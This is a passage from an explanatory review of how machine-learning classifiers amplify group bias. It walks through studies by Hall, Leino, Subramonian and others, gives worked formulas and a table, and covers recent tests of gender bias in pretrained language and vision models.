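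Amplification was strongest at the start of training. The networks quickly became accurate on images that fit the planted pattern, but they did badly on the others and improved on them only gradually. Late in training, amplification rose slightly each time the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how much the networks' weights are adjusted at each step.

Hall and colleagues thought that the early peak occurred because it is easier to recognize that an image is inverted than to recognize the object in it. To test this, they had the network predict inversion and used the objects as the groups. The network then reduced the bias early on instead of amplifying it. They also blended two photographs into each image, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The networks reduced the bias when the group was hard to see, but amplified it once the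 group was more visible than the class, and the amplification grew as the group became clearer.

This is the researchers' most useful result, because they changed the relative difficulty directly. It fits the lender's situation closely, since a form that states an applicant's sex makes the group trivial to recognize, while creditworthiness remains hard to predict. But the experiments cover only images, two groups and yes-or-no labels, so for a loan classifier this is a hypothesis to test.

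### Why the most accurate classifier can amplify bias

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) shows that some amplification would remain even if training worked perfectly. It uses a simpler definition of amplification, without groups: the share of examples predicted positive minus the share that are actually positive.

Suppose a classifier can combine everything it knows about a person into one number. Among people with each label, this number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages of the two curves are $D$ apart. If both labels are equally common, the cutoff that makes the fewest errors lies halfway between the averages. If a share $p$ has label 1 and $p$ is above one half, the best cutoff moves toward the label 0 curve by $\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a doubtful case is more likely to be a 1. The predicted positive rate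 is then

$$\hat p = 1 - (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{D}{2} - \tfrac{1}{D}\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right) - p\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{D}{2} - \tfrac{1}{D}\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its average. The closer the two curves are, the further the cutoff moves. With $p = 0.75$ and $D = 0.5$, it moves by 2.2 standard deviations, and the classifier labels 99% of people as 1. Any other cutoff would make more errors, so Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable.

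Applying the formula to each group shows what happens to a gap between them. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, 60% of men and 40% of women have label 1, and the classifier receives each person's sex as an input.

| Distance $D$ | Best possible accuracy | Men's predicted rate | Women's predicted rate | Gap (0.20 in the labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.6% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
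| 1 | 70.5% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 62.8% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The less information the classifier has about individuals, the more its predictions depend on their group's average, and the gap triples in the last row. The overall positive rate is 0.50 in the labels and in every row of predictions, so comparing overall rates would not reveal the problem. A classifier that makes no errors has zero amplification, but when errors are unavoidable, even the most accurate classifier can amplify bias substantially.

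Avoiding the amplification can reduce accuracy only slightly. With $D = 1$, a classifier without access to sex puts the cutoff halfway for everybody. Its accuracy is 69.1% instead of 70.5%, and the gap shrinks to 0.08. Withholding the group attribute works less well in real applications, because other features often reveal the group.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive the same push for language models that classify texts, such as biographies by occupation. If a model has learned its training data exactly, and the rest of the text depends on the label but not on the group, then signs of group $s$ shift the log odds of label 1 by

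$$\lambda(s) = \ln \frac{P(s \mid y = 1)}{P(s \mid y = 0)}$$

In the example with 60% and 40%, the shift is +0.41 for men and −0.41 for women. Matton and colleagues remove it without retraining by using a second model to rewrite each text with the group changed, then averaging the classifier's answers over the versions. On two text benchmarks and six language models, the results were often close to those from training on balanced data.

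Leino and colleagues also found unnecessary amplification. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network by many small adjustments, gives too much weight to weakly informative features when data are scarce. If most of the weak features favor the same label, these excess weights add up and the classifier predicts that label too often. On artificial data with 1,000 weak features and equally common labels, the predicted rate of that label was 24 percentage points too high.

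Because this excess comes from poor estimates, removing it need not reduce accuracy. In a network that judged whether celebrities were "attractive", the researchers kept only the most influential features in the last layer. The excess fell from 7.7 points to 0.2, and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. The same method hardly helped on the artificial data. An excess of positive predictions changes the gap between groups only if it affects the groups unequally, for instance because the weak features are more common among men.

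Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the term in yet another sense. They measure the gap in test error between two groups, first when one model serves both groups and then when each group has its own model. Bias is amplified if the ratio of the first gap to the second is above 1. For a simplified kind of network, they prove formulas for both gaps and show that amplification can occur even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading correlations. Large models were the most prone to it, particularly when there were about as many features as training examples.

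Strong penalties on the weights or very short training kept the ratio near 1, while Hall and colleagues saw the most amplification early in training. These results are compatible because the first concerns errors and the second concerns positive predictions. In a test on red and green digits, Subramonian and colleagues gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones wrong labels. Separate networks for each color did much worse on green digits. A shared network reduced the bias they measured, doing about equally well on both colors because it could learn from the red digits, which had fewer wrong labels.

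### Pretrained models used as classifiers

Many classifiers now start from a large model that someone else trained on web text or images. The science-answer study shows that fine-tuning such a model for one task can still amplify a gap. Most other recent tests measure something close to amplification, but they don't use the gap in the labels as a baseline.

Later work also supports the finding that balanced labels don't prevent bias. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) asked language models to guess people's occupations from biographies, with equal numbers of women and men in each of 28 occupations. The researchers removed names and pronouns, then inserted each of 470 first names into every biography, so that versions of a biography differed only in the name. The models identified the right occupation more often when the name's gender matched the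 occupation's stereotype. This shows that the false negative rate varies with the name's gender, but amplification also depends on false positives.

*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested five language models on predicting which students would pass a course, under instructions that favored one sex. The instructions had more effect when they favored the sex that already passed more often, which was girls in mathematics and boys in Portuguese. They mainly made the models more lenient toward the favored students, rather than harsher toward the others.

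Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) provide some indirect support for Hall and colleagues' result on how easily a model can recognize the group. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, they tested pretrained models that classify rows of a table using other labelled rows as examples. They consistently reduced the gaps between groups in positive rates and error rates, with little loss of accuracy, by choosing examples whose protected attribute was hard to predict.

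The evidence on size and accuracy is less clear. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) ran small open language models on 30,000 biographies and measured how differently they distributed women and men across occupations. Accuracy again predicted the gap poorly, as the gap was 24% for a model with 14% accuracy, 13% for one with 29%, and 28% for one with 47%. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues found that larger and better models carried more of their internal associations into searches for images and text, but they compared only three models. According to their summary of *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), which covered 131 versions of CLIP, the choice and filtering of training data predicted bias better than model size did. Neither study tests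 the V-shape, because both measure internal associations rather than how far a model's gap exceeds the gap in the labels.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, came closest to tracing a pretrained model's bias to its data. They labelled the apparent gender of people in a collection of 400 million captioned images. For each of 2,261 words such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in images captioned with that word to how strongly CLIP linked the word to women. A straight line through these points explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test images. The researchers attribute the rest to more complex patterns in the data or to amplification by the model, but the unexplained share doesn't measure amplification. If a model doubled every gap in its data, the points would still fall exactly on a straight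 line. The doubling would affect only the line's slope, which has no clear meaning here because the two axes use different units.
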